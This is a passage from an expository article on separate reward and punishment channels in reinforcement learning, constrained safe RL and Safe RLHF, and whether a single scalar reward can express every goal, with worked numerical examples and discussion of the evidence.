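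Separate predictions can still help an agent that has to guess about situations it hasn't seen. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (Connor and Trappenberg, 2013) studies signals that cancel an expected outcome. Suppose a lamp in the warehouse means that a parcel is waiting, worth +1, and a "sold out" sign beside the lamp means that there is no parcel. A simple predictor fits this by giving the lamp +1 and the sign −1. When the robot later sees the sign alone, the predictor outputs −1 instead of the correct value, 0, as if the sign warned of a collision.

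Connor and Trappenberg fix this by using one predictor for gains and another for losses, and by stopping either from going below zero. The sign can then cancel a predicted parcel without being treated as a punishment. In simulations with 50 training examples, this design made much smaller errors than a single predictor when the examples rarely showed a cancelling signal on its own. They attribute the improvement to the floor at zero, and write that without it, two predictors would do about as badly as one. Their task had no actions to choose, so it tests prediction and not decision-making.

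### Two best cases that no action attains

Adding the two estimates no longer gives the correct total value once each channel's estimate assumes the future actions that are best for that channel alone. Suppose the fork now has three options. The yard brings a large parcel worth +10 and a collision worth −8, the corridor brings a small parcel worth +3, and waiting earns nothing.

| Option | Gain | Loss | Total |
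|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | +10 | −8 | 2 |
| Corridor | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each channel runs ordinary Q-learning, the gain channel's estimate for the fork is 10, because the robot could take the yard, and the loss channel's estimate is 0, because the robot could avoid the yard. The estimates sum to 10, but the best total the robot can get is 3.

At the fork, the robot still picks the right option, the corridor, because it adds the gain and loss of each option. It goes wrong one decision earlier. If another door leads to a hall with a sure reward of +5, the robot compares that 5 with its estimate of 10 for the fork, walks to the fork and earns 3. More experience won't correct this, because each channel's estimate is already right for its own rewards.

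*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) traces the problem to a counterexample that Russell and Zimdars published in 2003. The solution is to update both channels as if the agent will next take the action with the highest summed estimate. At the fork, that action is to enter the corridor, so the gain channel learns 3, the loss channel learns 0, and the sum is correct.

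But if the two updates use the same next action, discount factor and step size, they again add up to a single Q-learning update. Splitting by sign then only shows how much of the total value comes from reward and how much from punishment. To make the learner behave differently, the designer has to change something else as well.

### A split forced by logarithms

Logarithmic Q-learning, which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2019, stores the agent's values on a logarithmic scale to make small differences easier to detect. Values of 0.010 and 0.009 differ by only 0.001, so a slightly inaccurate network could easily rank them wrongly. Their natural logarithms differ by about 0.105, as do those of 100 and 90.

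A logarithm doesn't exist for zero or for negative numbers, so the method can't store losses directly. It stores the size of the losses as a positive number in a second channel, and a tiny constant takes care of zero. To choose an action, the agent converts both channels back and subtracts:

$$Q = e^{\tilde{Q}^+} - e^{\tilde{Q}^-}$$

Averaging on a log scale creates a second difficulty. If an action gives a reward of 1 or 100 with equal probability, its average reward is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms gives a value equivalent to 10. The agent would therefore choose a certain reward of 20 instead. To avoid this, Van Seijen and colleagues first average random outcomes on the ordinary scale, then update the estimate on the log scale, with a separate step size for each stage.

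Fatemi and Tavakoli proved that a broad family of such methods finds the best policy, with any number of channels and a different scale for each. Their proof requires all channels to use the same next action, discount factor and step sizes. They also warn that a single channel's estimate is meaningful only when the agent recombines it with the others. Someone auditing the robot shouldn't read the loss channel as a forecast of collisions, at least while the shared choice of action is still changing.

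In tests on 55 Atari games, a version that switches from a logarithmic scale to a linear one for large values improved on whichever of the two pure scales did worse in a given game, and was competitive with the better one across many games. This supports the mixed scale but provides little evidence about splitting reward by sign, because the logarithmic method used for comparison already had the same two channels.

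Rewards can also be split by size instead of sign. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, rewards range from 10 for a pellet to 5,000 for a moving banana, and Fatemi and Tavakoli suggest separate channels for small, medium and large rewards.

### Separate weights and worst cases

Other researchers split rewards because they thought that brains do. Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Story of Two Streams*, added four settings to Q-learning and called the result Split Q-learning. At each step the agent adds its gain and loss estimates, takes the action with the highest total, observes $r^+$ and $r^-$, and updates the gain channel by

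$$Q^{+} \leftarrow \lambda_{+}Q^{+} + \alpha\Big(w_{+}r^{+} + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^{+}(s',a') - Q^{+}\Big)$$

The loss channel uses the same rule with its own $w_-$ and $\lambda_-$. The weight $w$ controls how strongly a new reward counts, and the decay $\lambda$ controls how much of the old estimate is kept. With all four set to 1, this is Q-learning run separately on each channel, so it can overvalue the warehouse fork.

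Lin and colleagues chose other settings to imitate biases seen in neurological and psychiatric disorders, but stressed that these were only loose models. Their "Parkinson's" agent multiplies losses by about 100. Their "addiction" agent keeps old gains at full strength and halves old losses at every update.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the paper's schedule of shrinking step sizes, the decay is so severe that an estimate settles at about 5% of its target after 100 visits to the same action. Forgetting this quickly is useful mainly when the rules keep changing.

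The paper's results are mixed, despite the claim in its abstract that the split methods consistently outperform standard Q-learning. Plain Q-learning beat standard Split Q-learning in 63 of 100 randomly generated gambling problems and lost in the other 37. It beat the agents with imitated disorders in 72 to 94 of the problems. In these problems the agent had no decisions to make after its first move, so in theory standard Split Q-learning and plain Q-learning should have behaved alike. The gap between them may come from how the software handled the split.

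The best agent in a card game that psychologists use to study decisions was the "chronic pain" agent, which discounts gains and remembers losses. It finished with about 1,146 points after 500 draws, less than a tenth of the 12,500 that a player would average by always drawing from a good deck.

The strongest results came from Pac-Man. The split agents outscored Q-learning both in the normal game and when Lin and colleagues randomly switched off, enlarged or reversed the gains or the losses every ten rounds. When the rewards were reversed, some of the forgetful agents did better than standard Split Q-learning. But the "chronic pain" agent hid in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored the food next to it, even though it lost a point with every step.

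MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017, has a different rule for the loss channel. Instead of the mildest loss that could follow an action, it learns the worst:

$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a')$$

This is the target, and the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose driving into a shelf gives a reward of −8 and γ is 0.9. Under the ordinary maximum, only the final move into the shelf has a negative estimate. The move before it has an estimate of 0, since the robot could still turn away. Under the minimum, the final move has an estimate of −8, the move before it −7.2 and the one before that −6.48. The negative estimates extend outwards from the shelf, so the robot can steer around the whole area.

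Using the minimum means assuming that the robot will later take the most harmful action available, which it would not choose. A narrow aisle that it could pass safely therefore looks dangerous. At the warehouse fork, adding the best gain to the worst loss gives 10 − 8 = 2, below the 3 that the robot can earn.

In Lin and colleagues' gambling problems, MaxPain beat plain Q-learning 53 times out of 100, about what chance would produce. They also report that it did poorly at Pac-Man.

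### Two policies that restrain each other

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) argues that the successors of MaxPain kept the reward and punishment channels too independent. Deep MaxPain (2018) used neural networks to estimate the values, and softDMP (2024) replaced the hard maximum and minimum with softer averages. In both, the channels interact mostly when the agent picks an action, so what the agent learns about danger doesn't affect its estimates of future gains.

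The three-option fork shows why this can matter. Suppose a goal-seeking policy picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{0.5Q^+}$, a pain-avoiding policy does the same with $e^{0.5Q^-}$, and the robot follows each policy half the time.

| Option | Goal-seeking alone | Pain-avoiding alone | Half of each | Goal-seeking, coupled once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 96% | 1% | 49% | 33% |
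| Corridor | 3% | 50% | 26% | 55% |
| Wait | 1% | 50% | 25% | 12% |

The robot that mixes the two policies equally chooses the yard most often. One policy favors the yard for its large parcel, and the other rates the corridor and waiting the same, so the mixture gives little probability to the corridor, which is the best compromise.

Wang and Uchibe make each policy the starting point, or "companion", for the other:

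$$\pi^+(a) \propto \neg\pi^-(a)\,e^{\eta Q^+(a)}, \qquad \neg\pi^-(a) \propto \pi^+(a)\,e^{\eta Q^-(a)}$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the goal-seeking policy, $\neg\pi^-$ is the pain-avoiding one, and η is a positive number. In the paper, the second formula has a negative η and a reversed sign, and η can differ between channels. The formulas come from maximising each channel's reward minus a penalty for departing from the other policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, divided by η. A smaller η therefore keeps the two policies more similar.

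The last column of the table shows one round of this update, starting from equal probabilities with η = 0.5. Multiplying the two factors gives $e^{0.5(Q^+ + Q^-)}$, which depends on the total, so the corridor becomes more likely. If the value estimates stayed fixed, ten rounds would raise its probability to 99%.

Coupling also changes what each channel learns. The gain channel's target is

$$y^+ = r^+ + \frac{\gamma}{\eta}\log\sum_{a'}\neg\pi^-(a')\,e^{\eta Q^+(a')}$$

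This is a soft maximum in which an option contributes little if the pain-avoiding policy rarely picks it. For a robot on its way to the fork, without discounting, the fork's gains are worth 10 under a hard maximum, 7.9 under a soft maximum with equal weights, and 2.8 under one with the pain-avoiding weights. The loss channel is still biased towards the worst option and values the fork at about −5.9. The two estimates add up to roughly −3, although the robot could earn +3. Although coupling removes the inflated gain, the method is still pessimistic about places where harm is possible but avoidable.

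Early in training, when the estimates are poor, the repeated multiplication can lock in a bad guess as quickly as a good one. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each companion policy with a uniform distribution, which has weight ε between 0 and 1.

They also store past experience in two separate buffers. They assign each experience to a buffer by comparing how likely the pain-seeking policy (which looks for the worst losses) and the goal-seeking policy would each have been to take the recorded action. Without separate buffers, a robot that avoids collisions well soon has few collisions left to learn from.

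#### The maze experiments

The first tests used two grid mazes, one of 9 by 9 cells and one of 36 by 19. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1, and a collision gave −0.1. Wang and Uchibe first trained the two policies independently, then used each as a fixed companion for the other. As they lowered η, the goal-seeking policy gradually shifted from taking shortcuts to keeping away from obstacles.

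Next they trained both policies together with η at 1,000, where a loss of 0.1 divides an option's weight by $e^{100}$, so an unblended companion rules the option out almost completely. With ε = 0, warnings about collisions did not spread through the maze, and the agent cut the maze's corners. With ε = 0.3, the warnings spread and the agent took safer routes. Values of ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave the best balance of short paths and few collisions, averaged over five runs.

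Separate buffers helped most when the coupling was strong. Agents with one buffer or none often reverted to risky shortcuts, while those with two continued to navigate stably. The second buffer made the map of losses more detailed but barely changed the map of gains.

Wang and Uchibe tested four learners, with five runs each, on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +5, and a collision carried a penalty of 0.5. The standard deep Q-network, which learns from one combined reward, took the longest paths and collided most. Soft Q-learning, which also has one reward but averages over actions, collided less, though its paths were still long. SoftDMP reduced collisions quickly at first and found efficient paths, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The coupled method learned slightly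 more slowly at the start but ended with comparable paths and steadier collision rates.

The paper plots path lengths and collision rates without giving the numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The comparison also favours the new method because Wang and Uchibe tuned its η and ε on the paper's tasks, but ran the older methods with the best settings from earlier studies.

The experiments also omit a more basic test, which is to give the single-reward learners a larger collision penalty. The two-channel methods let collisions influence behaviour through a separate policy, so they may in effect give a collision more than a tenth of the weight of a goal. A deep Q-network with a penalty of 2 instead of 0.5 might also have collided less. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence that coupled channels work better than independent ones is stronger than the evidence that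 two channels work better than one.

### What brains suggest

Wang and Uchibe, like Lin and colleagues, cite evidence that brains process reward and punishment through partly separate pathways. The older and better-established account has a single signed error, which is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes experiments from 1997 in which Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in macaques. The neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly and didn't respond to juice that a cue had predicted. They fired less when predicted juice failed to arrive. This pattern matches the error a standard value learner uses.

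Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, accepts that unpleasant events activate some dopamine neurons, but writes that these neurons don't seem to encode an error about punishment. However, *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* found that dopamine neurons' response to unpleasant events depends on how much reward the situation offers.

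The rival theory is valence-partitioned learning, in which one system predicts rewards and another predicts punishments, each with its own prediction errors. The theories differ over relief, such as when someone expects to lose a dollar and loses nothing. A single signed error would be the same as if they had unexpectedly won a dollar, whereas with two systems, only the punishment system has an error.

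In the preprint *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fitted both theories to the choices of 47 people who gambled for money in a brain scanner. The partitioned model explained the choices better, and its signals also tracked brain activity and the participants' ratings of how they felt. The fits suggested that people learn from rewards and punishments at different rates, so a simpler model with one value estimate and two learning rates might fit much of the same behaviour.

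Much of the same team also measured dopamine directly in three patients who were having electrodes implanted to treat tremor (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, *Subsecond fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, *Science Advances*, 2023). According to the paper's preprint, a carbon fibre in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, sampled dopamine ten times a second while the patients made choices that could win or lose them money. Dopamine levels reflected errors in predicting punishment as well as reward, apparently through independent pathways.

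Three patients is a very small sample, and each recording comes from one small spot. Each choice in the task also led either to a gain or nothing, or to a loss or nothing, so the patients never received a gain and a loss together, which is when a single number loses the most information. Earlier recordings in people don't fully match either theory. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* reports that when participants placed bets, their dopamine signal combined the reward prediction error with how much better or worse the outcome could have been.

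Brain scans and drug studies also provide evidence for separation. Carvalheiro and Philiastides (2023), in *Distinct spatiotemporal brainstem pathways of outcome valence during reward- and punishment-based learning*, report that learning from reward and learning from punishment involve different pathways in the human brainstem. In healthy volunteers, drugs that act on dopamine mainly affect learning from reward, and drugs that act on serotonin affect learning from punishment, with effects of around 0.3 standard deviations each. But serotonin also plays a part in learning from reward. Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, found that dopamine and serotonin have opposite effects on it.

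Models with a single prediction error still explain choices well in some tasks. In *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning*, a value-learning rule with a fixed learning rate best explained the choices of 20 people. But their feedback was either a reward or no reward, so the task couldn't have revealed a separate system for punishment.

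The way a brain handles punishment might also work badly in a robot. Suppose people's choices depended on the size of their rewards but not of their penalties, so that losing ten dollars deterred them no more than losing one. Copying this into the warehouse robot would be a mistake, because its designer wants it to work harder to avoid a collision with a penalty of 20 than one with a penalty of 8.

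Brains may have a reason for separate channels that computers lack. A dopamine neuron at rest fires only a few times a second, so its firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. A second channel for losses would get around that limit, much as logarithmic Q-learning needs one because negative numbers have no logarithm. An ordinary value estimate in a computer can take any negative value. Even conclusive evidence of two systems in the brain would therefore show only that the arrangement works for animals, and a designer would still have to test whether it helps a robot.

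### What a designer gains and gives up

Separate channels let a designer choose how fast the agent learns from each kind of outcome. With a step size of 0.5, one collision worth −8 moves the loss estimate from 0 to −4, so the robot becomes cautious at once. If only one trip in twenty ends in a collision, the true average is −0.4, so the robot at first overestimates the danger tenfold, and it takes several safe trips to bring the estimate down. The designer can accept this error for collisions and use a smaller step size for parcels, so that the robot learns their value more slowly but more accurately.

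She can also make the robot look further ahead for harm than for gain. A collision 50 steps away counts as −0.04 with a discount factor of 0.9 and as −4.8 with 0.99. But using two discount factors can make the robot act against its own plans. If it discounts gains at 0.9 and losses at 0.99, then ten steps from the yard it values the trip (+10 and −8) at about −3.7 and plans to avoid it. At the gate, the trip is worth +2, so the robot goes in if its only alternative is to wait for no reward.

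Fatemi and Tavakoli's proof also doesn't cover either option, because it requires the channels to share a discount factor and step sizes. The designer can adjust the agent in more ways but loses the guarantee that it will find the policy with the highest total reward.

If the robot's gain and loss estimates describe the same fixed policy, she can find what that policy would be worth if the collision penalty rose from 8 to 20 by multiplying the loss estimate by 2.5 and combining it with the gain estimate. This doesn't tell her the best policy under the new penalty, because a robot trained with that penalty might have taken different routes from the start. To count collisions or recalculate old rewards, she needs only a log that records gains and losses separately. Keeping that log takes much less work than keeping separate estimates, and the robot can go on learning from the sum.

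The other drawbacks are practical. Two channels need more computation and often more memory, and punishments can become too rare to learn from once the agent avoids them. The coupled method also adds the parameters η and ε, a weight for mixing the policies and a schedule for exploration. Wang and Uchibe set η and ε by hand.

They also distinguish their approach from safe reinforcement learning, which usually treats harm as a separate cost and sets a limit on it. A punishment channel learns from failures, so the robot must have some collisions first, and the channel doesn't limit how many.

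## Treating harm as a limit instead of a negative reward

The warehouse designer may not want to trade collisions against deliveries at all. She may want at most one collision per thousand trips, and as many deliveries as the robot can manage within that. Safe reinforcement learning usually writes such a goal as a *constrained* problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$$

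Here $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the *cost* (a second number that measures harm), and $d$ is the limit. Harm below the limit doesn't count against a policy, and no amount of reward makes up for average harm above it. The designer could instead minimise collisions subject to a minimum number of deliveries, so the limit, not the sign, distinguishes the two channels.

Suppose the harm limit is 1 and the agent can choose between A, B and C, with D arriving later.

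| Option | Benefit | Harm | Benefit − 2 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D (added later) | 20 | 6 | 8 |

Among the first three options, B is best under both the limit and a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of harm. Once D is available, it becomes the best option under the fixed penalty, even though it causes six times the permitted harm, while B is still best under the limit. This matters in training because a learner keeps finding options its designer hadn't thought of when setting the penalty.

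### A price that moves

The usual algorithm does put a price on harm, but it adjusts the price as it goes. It trains the agent on $R - \lambda(C - d)$, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and after each round it updates λ from the average harm $\bar C$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar C - d)\big)$$

So λ rises while the agent's harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. With α = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the agent picks D and exceeds the limit by 5, so λ rises by 0.5. After six such rounds, λ is 3. B now scores 4 and D scores 2, so the agent switches to B. B's harm equals the limit, so λ stops changing.

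Like the punishment channels of Wang and Uchibe, this algorithm learns from failures, since the agent chose D six times before the penalty was high enough to deter it. That is a serious drawback for a robot working among real shelves, but less of one for a language model if nobody acts on the answers it writes during training.

A designer who had fixed the penalty at 3 per unit of harm from the start would also have got B, as would any penalty between 2.6 and 5. More generally, if the agent may choose at random between policies, and at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit, there is always a penalty at which the constrained solution is among the best policies. The second channel adds control over the level of harm and a record of it. The designer states how much harm she accepts, and the algorithm searches for the penalty. The penalty needed depends on which other policies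 are available. Before D was added, any value between 1 and 5 would have worked.

"Among the best" allows for ties, which can be a problem. If the limit is 2 instead of 1, the best policy picks B 80% of the time and D 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 9.6 and an average harm of 2. The matching multiplier on harm is 2.6, which gives B and D the same score of 4.4. An agent trained with that fixed multiplier has no reason to prefer the right mixture to choosing D every time. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that when the best policy has to randomise, even the ideal multiplier doesn't turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

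When λ changes during training, the agent in this example alternates between D and B. It picks D while λ is below 2.6, which raises λ by 0.4, and B while λ is above 2.6, which lowers λ by 0.1. Over time it picks B four times for each D, so average harm matches the limit, but the policy the designer ends up with depends on when she stops training. Szepesvári saw the same oscillation in a small simulation when λ changed more slowly than the policy, but the policy settled when λ changed faster. He adds that it is hard to get people to accept randomised behaviour in applications where someone has to account for each decision.

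### What an average lets through

The limit applies to average harm, so a policy can stay within it and still cause rare disasters. If the limit is 1 again and we add an option E with a benefit of 200 and a harm of 20, the best policy within the limit is to pick E one time in twenty and C otherwise. This policy does very little most of the time and occasionally does something terrible, but its average harm is exactly 1 and its average benefit is 11.9, well above B's 7.

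If the designer meant that no single action should cause too much harm, she has to limit each action separately. Such a limit can make an option the best choice even when no fixed penalty per unit of harm would. For example, if she has only A to D and allows up to 4 units of harm per action, A is the best choice. No penalty would make A the best choice, because A beats B only when the penalty is below 1 and beats D only when it is above 5. A mixture of B and D with the same average harm as A has a higher average benefit, 14.8, but it causes 6 units of harm in 60% of cases.

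### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from the scores of a reward model trained on people's judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on harm to this process, and most later work on limits for language models starts from its design.

Dai and colleagues first changed how workers labeled answers. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. A worker who has to pick one overall winner must decide how much each quality counts, and the label doesn't record that decision. The researchers instead had workers mark each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime or self-harm, and then rank pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the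 time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The improvement is modest, and the workers needed written guides to judge the two qualities separately.

Some evidence also suggests that the two labels carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper by much of the same team, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label. It also tried an adaptive multiplier.

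Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings alone aren't enough for the cost model. They teach it only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well, and a rule such as "the cost must be at most zero" would mean nothing. The safe and unsafe labels supply the missing zero. With $s = +1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, the cost model's loss on a pair is

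$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $y_l$ is the other, and σ is the logistic function. The comparison term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The label terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. For example, a label term adds about 2.13 to the loss if a harmful answer has a score of −2, but only 0.13 if the score is +2. Zero therefore marks the boundary people drew between harmful and harmless answers, unlike the zero of an ordinary reward.

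Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. A model can still give harmful answers and meet such a limit. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and a harmful one with a cost of +6 average −3.

Their update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

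$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda(\bar C - d)$$

In the last round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. One update would raise λ to 1.08 if the average cost was 2 above the limit, or lower it to 0.92 if the cost was 2 below. After a long safe stretch, the extra λ on the right-hand side makes λ change more slowly, although Dai and colleagues write that λ quickly reflects any change in the model's potential harm. Starting from 0.1, with the cost again 2 above the limit, λ needs more than 100 updates to get back to 1.

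The policy's update divides both the helpfulness and harm terms by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, helpfulness has a weight of one quarter and harm a weight of three quarters. The division also keeps a very large λ from making the training steps enormous.

#### The results

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the team's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also scored the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons.

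To test whether adjusting the weight on harm during training mattered, the team also trained models with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with the two lowest and three highest weights sacrificed one goal to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged them. This is weaker evidence for adjusting the weight than it seems, because in theory some fixed weight should do as well. The right one may have been between two of the weights they tried. In the example with options A to D, D scores highest at weights of 1 and 2, and B and C tie at 5, so these seven weights would have missed the range where B is clearly best. Adjusting the weight may also lead the model along a better path during training. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

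Another comparison used ordinary RLHF with one overall preference per pair. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Since this version had neither separate labels nor a limit, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

The limit also restricts only the harm that the cost model can detect. In the second and third rounds, the cost model put about 85% of test answers on the correct side of zero. The 2.45% figure is more convincing than any score from the cost model because people labelled the answers.

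### Refusals and later designs

A model that refuses every request satisfies any sensible harm limit, and only the helpfulness reward discourages it from doing so. If C in the table is a refusal, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5 makes the best policy refuse half the time, and lowering it to 0 makes it always refuse. A fixed penalty above 5 per unit of harm also makes it always refuse, even if the designer would have accepted one unit of harm. The falling λ is supposed to prevent this, and Dai and colleagues report that the third round of training mostly preserved the existing level of safety instead of increasing it.

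The rise in helpfulness makes blanket refusal unlikely, but neither the Elo scores nor the share of harmful answers shows how many harmless requests the model refused. Errors in the cost model can also cause such refusals. If it misclassifies a harmless question about medicine doses as dangerous, the policy learns to refuse it, and the measured average cost falls. An auditor would need to count these refusals separately.

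Later work has mostly changed the form of the limit or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit, and proposes HC-RLHF, which aims to provide such a guarantee with high confidence. A guarantee about a learned cost still can't rule out harm that the cost model fails to recognise. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the reward model, cost model and moving λ to models that handle images as well as text.

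*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other variants. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a model with a good average can still give a few terrible answers. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the language model generates text, without changing its weights, so a designer could change the trade-off without retraining the model.

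*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, which can work if it applies only to harm above the limit. With a penalty of 3 points per unit of excess, A scores 1, B 7, C 2 and D 5. B still scores highest if the designer makes the penalty a hundred times larger, whereas a large penalty on all harm would have made the agent choose C. She still has to measure harm separately to know where the excess begins.

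### Whether one number is enough

If a limit on harm can do something that a fixed penalty can't, perhaps a single reward can't express every goal. That would contradict Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, argue that an agent that maximises a simple reward in a rich enough world will develop most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff its rivals. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned sophisticated play in Go, chess and shogi from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. They warn readers not to confuse their claim about intelligence with Sutton's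 claim, but they also write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted combinations can't produce every trade-off. For example, no weight on harm makes option A the best choice once D exists. Weighted combinations also can't produce strict priorities. If any reduction in harm outweighs any benefit, then C has to beat an option with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 0.01. That requires a weight above 9,800, and a smaller harm would require a higher one, so no finite weight is enough for every case.

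They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing and adapt quickly when priorities change. They add that after an accident, its operators can see which trade-off it made, whereas with a single reward they learn only that the chosen action scored highest. Operators could see much of this with a single reward too, by logging the separate amounts before they are combined.

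Vamplew and colleagues also think that maximising a single reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up building a corporation to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. A second reward would help only if it measured what the first one left out, and they concede that several objectives don't guarantee control over a superhuman system. They accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution gave animals hunger and thirst, but they think building them in is more practical.

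The two sides are partly answering different questions. Agents might become highly capable by maximising a badly chosen number, so Silver and colleagues could be right about how agents gain abilities even if one number is a poor way to specify what they should do.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one number is enough. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. A single reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

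- Completeness: of any two histories, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the alternative outcome is the same.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a discount factor, which may depend on the step, and changes nothing else.

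A goal with a limit on average harm violates independence and continuity. With the limit at 1, the designer prefers B to D, because D exceeds the limit. Now suppose the agent does C five times in six, and she must choose B or D for the sixth. With D, the average benefit is 5 and the average harm is 1. With B, the average benefit is about 2.8 and the average harm about 0.17. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers D for its higher benefit, which violates independence. She also prefers B to C and C to D, yet no gamble between B and D is exactly as good as C, which violates continuity. B alone is better than C, but any chance of D puts the gamble over the limit and makes it worse than C.

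This is compatible with the earlier result that some penalty on harm reproduces the constrained solution. That penalty depends on the available options, whereas Bowling and colleagues want one reward that expresses the goal in any environment. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a broad class of goals, including constrained ones, cannot be written as a fixed reward for states and actions.

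Some other goals can't be expressed as a reward only because the reward can't depend on the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no reward based on the current state and action can express certain tasks. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep to the same side in two aisles and doesn't mind which side. Whatever rewards she assigns to each side of each aisle, the combined total for left-left and right-right equals the combined total for left-right and right-left, so the two consistent policies can't both earn more than the two inconsistent ones. The problem disappears if the robot's state records which side it chose in the first aisle.

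Aversion to risk can require the same fix. Suppose an agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total enough, she wants the agent to choose 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do that only if it remembers the first reward.

Extra memory doesn't help with a limit on the average, a strict priority or an incomplete ranking. If a designer can't say how many damaged shelves would be as bad as a lost parcel, she has no complete ranking for a reward to express. She can keep the two numbers separate and let someone else compare them, but the robot still needs a rule for how to act until they do.

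For goals that meet the five conditions, the theorem also gives the sign of a reward a meaning. The designer's preferences determine the reward function up to multiplication by a positive number. She can't add a constant to every reward, because histories can differ in length and the constant would favour longer or shorter ones, as it did in the maze. A step has a positive reward if she prefers a history made up of that step alone to no history, and a negative reward if she prefers no history.

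## Turning praise, criticism and comparisons into a training signal

Bowling and colleagues could assign a meaning to a reward's sign because they started from a designer's complete preferences. In practice, a learner must learn from what people type, click or say, and a person who presses a "good" button may not intend the meaning built into the learning algorithm.

### What trainers mean by praise

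In *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2005), Thomaz and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The trainers couldn't tell the robot what to do. They dragged a mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and the software passed a number between −1 and +1 to an ordinary Q-learning agent. They could also click on an object to show what the message was about, but the agent didn't use this information.

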